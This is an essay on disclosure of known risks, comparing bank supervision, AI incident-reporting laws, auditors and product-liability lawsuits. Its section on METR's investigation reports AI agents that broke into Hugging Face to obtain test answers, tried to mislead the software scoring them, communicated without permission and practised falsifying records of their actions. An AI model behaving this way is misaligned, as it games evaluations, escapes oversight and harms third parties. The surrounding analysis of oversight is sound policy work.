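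A similar reporting duty for AI companies would have applied to a decision like OpenAI's about the Tumbler Ridge user. Immunity would remove the fear of a privacy lawsuit. But people confide in chatbots, and a company afraid of penalties might report thousands of harmless users to the police. Such a law would do much less for an evaluator's warning about a model, because banks' reports mainly concern what customers do with the bank's services.

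### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners can read internal documents and question managers without waiting for a tip. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, records the problems its examiners find as "matters requiring attention" or, if more urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". These findings and the ratings examiners give each bank are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the regulator, and a bank needs its permission to show them to investors or depositors. Regulators have had to publish most formal enforcement orders since about 1990, but the findings that precede an order stay secret.

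Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. When it failed on 10 March 2023 it had 31 open findings, triple the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The Federal Reserve later published the list:

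| When examiners raised them | Findings still open | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to February 2021 | 7 | Technology, data and suppliers |
| August 2021 | 2 | Lending |
| November 2021 | 6 | Ability to meet withdrawals |
| May 2022 | 3 | Board, internal audit and risk management |
| June to August 2022 | 3 | Financial crime controls and loan losses |
| October 2022 | 4 | Control of access to computer systems |
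| November 2022 | 2 | Interest-rate modelling and trust services |
| December 2022 to January 2023 | 4 | Information security and suppliers |

On 8 March SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

SVB's published accounts showed the paper losses on its bonds, but investors could not have known that, 16 months before the run, examiners had criticised its plans for meeting withdrawals, or that they had criticised its board the following May. SVB was allowed to disclose those weaknesses in its own words, but not to say that its regulator had found them.

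The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also concluded that its own supervisors had not fully recognized how vulnerable the bank was or made it fix known problems quickly enough. It found that looser rules after a 2018 law and a less assertive style of supervision had made their work harder. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that regulators do not publish, about its technology, but they dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

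A witness whose testimony the House Oversight Committee (2023) published argued instead that examiners had become distracted from the basic financial risks that cause banks to fail. The list of 31 open findings gives this some support, since 15 concerned technology, data security or suppliers and only one concerned interest rates. But six concerned withdrawals, so supervisors had identified one of the problems that destroyed the bank and still did not get it fixed in time. Fortune (2023) reported that the Fed's reviewers thought tougher requirements might not have saved SVB but would probably have made it more resilient.

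### Should supervisors' findings be public?

Regulators give two main reasons for secrecy. Bankers speak more openly to examiners, and examiners write more bluntly, if nobody else will read the report. Publishing a finding could also start a run that destroys a bank whose problems were fixable.

The second reason is stronger, since banks must answer examiners' questions anyway. But SVB suffered a run despite the secrecy, and by then it was less able to repay depositors. In November 2021 interest rates were still close to zero and its bonds had lost little value, so it could have sold many of them to repay worried depositors. By March 2023 selling them would have revealed ruinous losses. Secrecy also protected the supervisors, because nobody outside could ask why the findings remained open.

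In *Observing Enforcement* (2022), Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy found that after Congress made regulators publish serious enforcement orders, regulators intervened earlier and more often, and banks' capital improved. They also found that uninsured depositors withdrew money from the banks named in the orders, and that failing banks failed sooner. Publication therefore seems to make supervisors more active but reduce stability somewhat. Ordinary findings are more numerous and less serious than formal orders, so publishing them all could be more disruptive. Regulators could instead publish only those that a bank leaves unresolved for a year or more.

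The fear of runs is a poor argument for keeping warnings about AI models secret. Depositors who lose confidence in a bank can cause the failure they fear by withdrawing their money, but customers who lose confidence in a dangerous model and stop using it usually become safer.

The Fed released more than two dozen confidential documents about SVB only after the bank had failed. Investors are still obtaining other records through the courts. In August 2026 a judge let them add a fraud claim against SVB's auditor, KPMG, based on about 300 new allegations from KPMG's files, according to Kessler Topaz's *SVB Investor's Securities Fraud Claims Against KPMG Given Green Light*. Kessler Topaz represents the investors, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

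### Wells Fargo's sham accounts

Misconduct at Wells Fargo continued despite years of warnings through confidential channels. Managers set such high sales targets that branch staff opened accounts customers had not requested, and some forged signatures. Employees called the ethics line, and some said they lost their jobs for it. In 2017 OSHA ordered the bank to pay about $5.4 million to a manager it had dismissed in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics line. The bank contested the order.

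The bank's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), admitted in a 2017 review that its examiners had also known, in early 2010, of 700 internal whistleblower complaints about sales abuses. The examiners questioned Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, but did not make sure that the bank investigated the cause, and customers could not read about the complaints or the questioning.

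In December 2013 the Los Angeles Times published an investigation based on internal bank documents, court records and interviews with 35 current and former employees. The Los Angeles city attorney began investigating after reading it and sued the bank in May 2015 under California's law against unfair business practices.

Federal regulators and the city settled with the bank for $185 million in September 2016. The public first learned from the settlement that staff might have opened about two million unauthorised accounts and that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over them. An investigation for the bank's independent directors found that the board had also learned the number of dismissals from the settlement. The bank later raised its estimate of possibly unauthorised accounts to 3.5 million.

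The larger penalties came after the publicity. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing, a restriction it lifted in 2025. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. That included $500 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors by promoting sales figures that included accounts customers did not want or use. Banks must also file a suspicious activity report on suspected crimes by their own staff, whatever the amount, but the law still forbids anyone to reveal whether Wells Fargo filed one.

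Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. She had helped prepare a 2015 memo for the board's risk committee, which the OCC also received. The memo left out how many employees had lost their jobs over sales abuses and how few of the suspicious cases the bank had investigated.

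## Mandatory incident reports and outside auditors

Banks must report suspicious customers to the government. Since January 2026, developers of the most powerful AI models have had to report certain accidents involving their own products to California. New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar requirements. The company itself writes these reports, so they are not whistleblowing. They are also compulsory, unlike the reports that pilots send to NASA.

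### How a warning becomes a government record

Suppose an evaluator at a large frontier developer finds that a model used inside the company has been disguising its actions to evade monitoring software, and tells a manager. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this could be a "critical safety incident", which the company must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Act does not specify whether discovery occurs when the evaluator notices the behaviour or when managers agree that it meets the definition. A company that debated the finding for a month could argue that the 15 days had not begun.

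The state asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The report need not include the evaluator's own words or mention that staff disagreed about how serious the incident was. If the company learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

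Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, but it has to review only the reports from developers. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 gives the Office no power to demand more information from the developer or to stop the developer from using the model. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for those that don't.

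### California, New York and the EU compared

*State AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, shows that the American states use similar definitions but different deadlines. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents promptly, and a code of practice supplies the deadlines. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

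| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Largely the same | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach |
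| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if danger is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or an authority such as the police if danger is imminent | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the government can do | Review the report, pass it on, and sue over violations | Administer the law and sue over violations | Demand information, test the model, and restrict or recall it |
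| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

From 1 January 2027, Illinois will have the same deadlines and maximum penalties as New York. Companies there will report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

In Europe, the company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. California doesn't require the updates or the final report.

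The triggers for reporting differ even more than the deadlines. If a company discovered on 1 March that hackers had stolen a model, it would have to tell the AI Office by 6 March. It would have to file an incident report with California only if the theft led to someone's death or injury.

### Warnings that trigger no report

Three of the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53 require actual harm. The fourth, deception by a model, does not, but the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. So if an engineer finds before release that a model gives usable instructions for disabling a power grid, the finding is not an incident under the law, because nobody has used the instructions yet. Nor is an evaluator's calculation that there is a 5% chance a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

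The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a difficult case. No deaths or injuries were reported, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's agents tried to mislead the software that scored them, on a test meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. A company in OpenAI's position could still argue that this attempt did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Breaking into another company looks much more like the "serious cybersecurity breach" in the European code, although it is unclear how far European law covers unreleased models.

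Some earlier warnings may reach the state in other documents. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they generally have to explain the redactions and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

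The company writes these summaries as well. SB 53's ban on false statements would probably not stop it from reporting its own conclusion accurately without mentioning the evaluator who disagreed.

### Who may read the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, along with the summaries about internal use and the reports that covered employees make under the Act. The legislature said that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to hide the details of a security flaw, especially one the company hasn't fixed yet, but a weaker reason to hide the company's name and the harm its model did. The exemption also has no time limit.

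From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Even a few details could identify a company, so officials might publish very little. For example, a reader might learn that California received three reports in a year, but not whose models were involved.

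Illinois has a similar exemption, but KPMG lists none in New York's AI law. New York's general records law already lets agencies withhold business information if its release would cause substantial competitive injury.

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision, made it easier for federal agencies to withhold business information. The Freedom of Information Act exempts "confidential" commercial information that the government obtains from a company or another person. When companies were required to submit the information, most courts had for decades let agencies use this exemption only if disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to collect. The case began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The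 Court rejected the competitive harm requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too.

An AI company that gave a federal agency an incident report under a promise of secrecy would probably meet that test. It would not have to show that a competitor could profit from the report. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, but courts disagree about what this adds for business information. Congress can still demand records withheld from the public.

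### How the nuclear regulator differs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, publishes many of the reports it receives. Plant operators must notify it of an emergency within an hour and of less urgent events within four or eight hours. The NRC posts the notices on its website, usually within days, and names the plant but withholds sensitive security information.

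Operators must also report some dangers that have hurt nobody. For example, they have eight hours to report any condition that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if the plant never needed the system while it was faulty. An AI developer with an equivalent duty would have to report that its monitoring software had been switched off for a week, whether or not a model had misbehaved in that time.

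Even the NRC keeps some safety reports secret. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold reports that a nuclear industry body had given it voluntarily. The court thought the industry might stop sharing such reports if the public could read them.

Nuclear workers can warn the NRC directly by calling a hotline or talking to an inspector based at their plant. They can report that a safety measure is inadequate without proving that anyone broke a rule. NRC staff then decide whether to inspect the plant themselves or ask its operator to investigate, and they write to the worker with the result. Asking the operator saves inspectors' time, but it returns the problem to the company the worker was trying to bypass and may help managers guess who complained.

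The system failed at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer there, warned his managers that the plant was moving more hot fuel into a storage pool during refuelling than its safety analysis allowed. NRC staff had known about the practice for years without stopping it. Galatis petitioned the agency in 1995, and Time magazine put his story on its cover the following March. In 1997 the NRC fined the plant's owner $2.1 million for a wide range of violations at Millstone.

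### Auditors who work for the company

An outside auditor can read a company's internal records without being an employee. Illinois is the first state to require such audits of frontier AI developers. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The developer therefore chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

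Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The public records law does not require state officials to release the full version or the auditor's notes if they obtain them. The audit checks compliance with the rules on safety frameworks, so a company could pass it while releasing a model that its own engineers consider dangerous.

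California's law of September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. They must give their report to the company they audited, but they do not have to send it to the state or publish it. The report must list any important records or systems the auditor could not examine, which would be very useful to outsiders if they saw it.

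The law bars auditors from checking their own work or having financial ties that could impair their judgement, although they may charge a reasonable fee. People working on an audit may not negotiate for a job with the company during it. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards, but lawmakers dropped that rule.

Auditors' staff get limited protection. An auditing firm may not punish an employee for telling the authorities that the firm broke the auditing rules, but this protection does not cover an employee who reports that the client's model is dangerous. If the client had broken the law, California's general whistleblower statute might protect that employee.

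A related California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations" from 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

Research from another industry suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that normally hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment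 alone. AI audits also rely more on judgement than pollution readings do, which probably gives auditors more room to please the client.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would require outside evaluators to warn the government directly. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

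Auditors of listed companies already have a weaker duty of this kind. Since 1995, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act and sees the board fail to deal with it must report that failure to the board. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must. Auditors have rarely used this procedure. Anthropic's draft would send the warning to the government sooner and cover dangers as well as crimes. However, the word "imminent" could exclude an evaluator who expects the next generation of models to be unsafe.

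The government could do little with most such warnings. Only the Department of Commerce could try to block a model, and it would have to show a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk. The risk would have to meet SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The clauses overriding state laws cover incident reports and outside evaluation. Anthropic has promised to rewrite those clauses.

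The bill grew out of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would also require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. The framework would give evaluators the unredacted report and require them to publish a review of it, including any disagreement with the company's risk estimate. Evaluators could not reveal trade secrets or national security information, but would otherwise be largely free to publish, even about how the company had treated them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for state legislators, quotes these terms in full.

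| | Illinois | California (AB 1405) | Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer hire an auditor? | Yes, from 2028 | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The client | The developer |
| What can the public read? | A summary and a redacted report | Whatever the company releases | The evaluator's own review |
| Must the auditor warn the government? | No such duty in KPMG's summary | No | Yes, within 72 hours if the risk is imminent |

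### METR's investigation at OpenAI

No American law yet requires an AI company to let outsiders investigate an accident. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR urged companies to have independent researchers conduct or at least review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI agreed to an investigation on 29 July 2026, and METR published the results on 26 August.

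Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out the investigation and reported it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back after each of their first two reports to the company to deal with gaps in the data. The number of records they had of what individual agents had done and thought grew from about 285 at first to about 1,300 by the third visit. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

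The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were good enough. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR had secured the right to describe the general terms of the agreement and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without this being disclosed in the report. METR said OpenAI had not. The report marks one place where OpenAI cut details of how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100.

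The public still learned a lot from outsiders who examined the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had announced in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, and had described parts of the incident at a security conference. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack, and found that some had practised falsifying the records of their own actions.

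The investigators acknowledged that they had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents made mistakes that the team sometimes missed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. It estimated that its records covered a little over 90% of the investigated agents' activity on their main message board.

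METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh that risk. Neither would the NTSB, which can subpoena records after a plane crash and does not let the airline edit its report.

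One reader, commenting on an online forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted companies to grant access like the NTSB's and suggested that, if they don't, the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. The reader blamed OpenAI, not METR, for the restrictive terms. That seems fair, since METR disclosed the terms and obtained much more data than OpenAI first offered. But OpenAI decided each time whether to let the investigators return, and about five weeks after the report came out, it dismissed Korbak, their main contact there. METR had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, and that question became part of California's lawsuit in November.

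## Lawsuits: document discovery, sealing and liability for known risks

OpenAI could limit which questions METR's investigators examined and what they published. A company has less control over discovery in a lawsuit. But most of what plaintiffs learn in discovery stays between the two sides unless someone files it in court, and many cases settle first.

### What the public can see at each stage

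Suppose an engineer warns managers by email that an AI agent that runs household appliances sometimes switches off carbon monoxide alarms. The company sells the agent anyway, and the gas injures a family whose alarm was off. The family sues in an American federal court without knowing about the email.

The lawsuit begins with a complaint, which anyone can usually read. The family's lawyers may allege "on information and belief" that the company knew of the fault, which means they think so but have no direct knowledge. Lawyers need a reasonable basis for their allegations, but nobody has tested these allegations yet.

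The company then usually files a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required those facts to make the claim plausible, which is hard for a family whose best evidence is inside the company. A leak or a newspaper investigation can supply enough facts for the case to continue.

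A judge who refuses to dismiss a case has not found that the company did anything wrong. In a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, the judge let the case continue because she was "not prepared to hold" that a model's output is speech, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The company generally cannot appeal such a ruling until the case ends. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied that rule to Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from many claims over what users post. An immediate appeal would have let companies delay discovery, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

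In discovery, the family's lawyers may find the engineer's email and question the engineer about it. Discovery works only if the company has kept its records and searches them honestly. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright have accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools for searching its data. If a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable.

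The public sees almost none of this, because the parties exchange documents directly. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court let a judge forbid a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained through discovery as a defendant. In large cases, the two sides often agree on a protective order that lets each mark its own documents confidential without a judge reading them first.

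Secrecy becomes harder to justify once the family's lawyers file the email in court. They might file it to oppose summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence is too weak to need a trial. A protective order requires only "good cause", but federal courts in California generally require "compelling reasons" to seal evidence about the merits of a case. A trade secret can be a compelling reason, but embarrassment alone is not. News publishers can also join a case to argue for access. Bloomberg Industry Group tried this in the New York Times case in September 2026, and Microsoft, another defendant, opposed the attempt, according to PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026).

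| Stage | What the public can usually see | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff's allegations, sometimes with redactions | Nothing |
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | The legal arguments and the decision | Whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim |
| Discovery | Almost nothing | Nothing, although the lawyers learn a great deal |
| Ruling on summary judgment | Evidence that the parties file, with some redactions | Whether a jury could reasonably find for the plaintiff |
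| Trial | Testimony, exhibits and the verdict | What the jury finds, subject to appeal |
| Settlement | Often only that the case has ended | Usually nothing about fault |

Only about 1% of federal civil cases reach trial. The company may offer the family more money in return for silence, and a family with medical bills has good reason to accept. A judge doesn't normally have to approve a settlement between private adults, and protective orders often require the lawyers to return or destroy the other side's documents when the case ends. As a result, other people who use the same agent may never hear about the email.

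Confidentiality can protect an injured person's privacy and make a case easier to settle. This justifies hiding names, medical details and perhaps the settlement amount, but not a danger that still threatens other people. Since 1990, Florida has refused to enforce agreements that conceal a public hazard. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried and failed to limit secrecy in federal lawsuits over dangerous products.

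### How knowledge increases liability

The engineer's email could help the family in three ways. First, it could help them prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the engineer estimated a 5% chance of $100 million in harm, the expected harm was $5 million, and the company should have paid for a $1 million repair. Without the email, the company could argue that nobody had reason to think the probability was so high.

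The email also supports a failure-to-warn claim. In California, manufacturers are liable for failing to warn of risks that were known, or that the best scientific knowledge of the time could have revealed. The email proves that the company knew, so the family's experts don't have to show that it could have known.

A company's knowledge of a danger matters most for punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, which requires that the company was aware of the danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the problem. The jury had awarded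 $125 million, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

California also generally allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or senior manager took part in the misconduct or approved it. A warning that stops with a junior manager is therefore less likely to lead to punitive damages than one that reaches the chief executive. This gives companies an incentive to keep warnings from the people with the most power to act on them. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors work against that incentive at large AI developers.

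### Does this discourage companies from studying their products?

Ford might have avoided punitive damages if it had never run the crash tests. Critics argue that liability for known risks therefore discourages companies from looking for them. A simple calculation shows when they are right.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the household agent has the alarm fault. A $1 million study would certainly reveal the fault, and a repair would remove it. If it isn't repaired, the fault would cause $100 million in harm. If the company never investigated, the victims would have a 40% chance of winning their case. If it knew and did nothing, they would have a 90% chance, and the jury would add $200 million in punitive damages.

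| Company's choice | Calculation | Expected cost if the repair costs $10 million | Expected cost if the repair costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not investigate | 20% × 40% × $100 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Investigates and repairs any fault | $1 million + 20% × cost of repair | $3 million | $11 million |
| Investigates and ignores any fault | $1 million + 20% × 90% × $300 million | $55 million | $55 million |

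The company saves money by investigating when the repair is cheap. But if the repair costs $50 million, the company saves $3 million by not investigating, even though the repair would prevent twice that much harm. An AI company could easily face such a costly repair, since fixing a dangerous model may mean delaying a product worth billions.

That result assumes that an ignorant company usually wins, but courts can hold a company liable for what it should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that asbestos makers must have the knowledge of an expert in their field and must test their products. If this rule raised the victims' chance of winning against the ignorant company to 80%, ignorance would cost $16 million, and investigating would be cheaper even with the $50 million repair. The economist Steven Shavell similarly concluded in 1992 that negligence law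 can give companies the right incentive to study a risk if courts penalise them for failing to obtain information that was worth its cost.

Victims must show what a study that nobody ran would have found, which is difficult. It is easier if other companies routinely run the same test, or if the defendant promised in a published safety framework to run it, and much harder if the danger is new. For the very largest harms, victims may also be unable to collect full damages, because the company may not have enough money to pay them.

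Federal Rule of Evidence 407 also reduces the legal risk of repairing a product. Plaintiffs cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was possible if the company denies it. Most courts protect only the repair, not the investigation that led to it, so a frank report on an accident can still become evidence. California's state courts also allow evidence of later repairs in some product liability cases.

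Nobody has good data on how many studies companies avoid, because a study that never began leaves few traces. But fear of liability does affect what people write down. For example, lawyers have told data breach investigators not to produce reports. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists self-censorship by employees among the risks of letting outsiders review an AI company. But it also cites research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

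### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2002 Ray DeGiorgio, an engineer at General Motors (GM), approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving. The airbags might then not inflate in a crash.

GM's engineers knew by 2005 that cars were stalling in this way, but they rejected repairs partly because of the cost. They treated stalling as an inconvenience for customers, since a driver could still steer. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that the engineers did not understand that the switch also disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper had suggested that connection in a 2007 crash report.

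DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch in 2006 but kept the same part number. Anyone who later compared crashes in older and newer cars had no reason to suspect that the switches were different.

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 after her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt lost power. Her parents sued GM. Their expert, Mark Hood, compared her ignition switch with a newer one and discovered that GM had changed the part. GM engineer Ray DeGiorgio denied knowing about the change when the family's lawyer questioned him under oath in April 2013. GM's own expert confirmed Hood's finding. Because GM had changed the switch four years before Melton's crash, a rule like the federal one limiting evidence of repairs made after an injury would not have kept the change from a jury.

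GM settled the case before trial in September 2013, for a reported $5 million on confidential terms. A month later GM obtained a document from the switch's manufacturer showing that DeGiorgio had approved the change. It began recalling cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million for the defect. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The Meltons' lawsuit revealed the defect, but GM's lawyers learned of it more than nine months before the public did. GM had settled earlier claims over crashes in which airbags failed to inflate, so those families' lawyers could not easily compare what they had found. Valukas reported that outside lawyers had warned GM about the risk of punitive damages. GM's lawyers could settle cases for up to $5 million without the general counsel's approval. The general counsel told the Senate he first heard of the defect in February 2014.

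Secrecy contributed to the delay, but so did the federal car safety regulator, which considered investigating the airbags in 2007 and again in 2010 and decided against it both times. A public record of the first settlements would still have given the regulator and other families more information.

### How lawsuits opened the tobacco companies' files

Lawsuits against tobacco companies ended very differently, partly because states brought them. Minnesota and a health insurer sued the main American cigarette makers in 1994 and obtained more than 30 million pages in discovery. The companies claimed privilege over many of the most revealing documents, but the judge ordered them to hand over about 39,000, relying largely on the crime-fraud exception. The case settled in May 1998, just before the jury began deliberating.

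Minnesota's settlement required the tobacco companies to keep their documents in a depository open to the public. A settlement with 46 other states that November required them to put documents online, and researchers can still search millions of them in an archive at the University of California, San Francisco. A paralegal had helped make these disclosures possible by leaking thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, including a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer called nicotine addictive. Yet in 1994 the heads of the largest tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A state can insist on publication because it represents the public, while a grieving family has less power to refuse a confidential offer.

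### Tumbler Ridge

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge are still at an early stage. The attack on 10 February 2026 killed eight people and wounded 27 (Government of British Columbia, 2026). OpenAI then told the police about the account it had banned the previous June. Fortune (2026) reported the first claim, in a Canadian court, a month after the attack. Seven families sued in California in April, and many more victims sued later. British Columbia sued in September to recover its costs, including those of a new school, and to change how OpenAI handles violent conversations. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reported 41 suits in the California federal court by November.

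The victims allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Canadian police. Later complaints add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* quotes one complaint making this claim "on information and belief", which means the lawyers inferred it rather than saw it in a document.

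OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, took part in the original decision. He said the investigators reported to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no role. The statements NPR quotes do not deny that staff recommended calling the police. British Columbia's complaint doesn't independently confirm the recommendation, because it relies on the Wall Street Journal and whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

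Even proof of the recommendation might not be enough to win. American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, even one they know may be coming. California's Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI argued in November that courts should not hold it to that standard. The company also argued that the conversations are protected speech, that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, and that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

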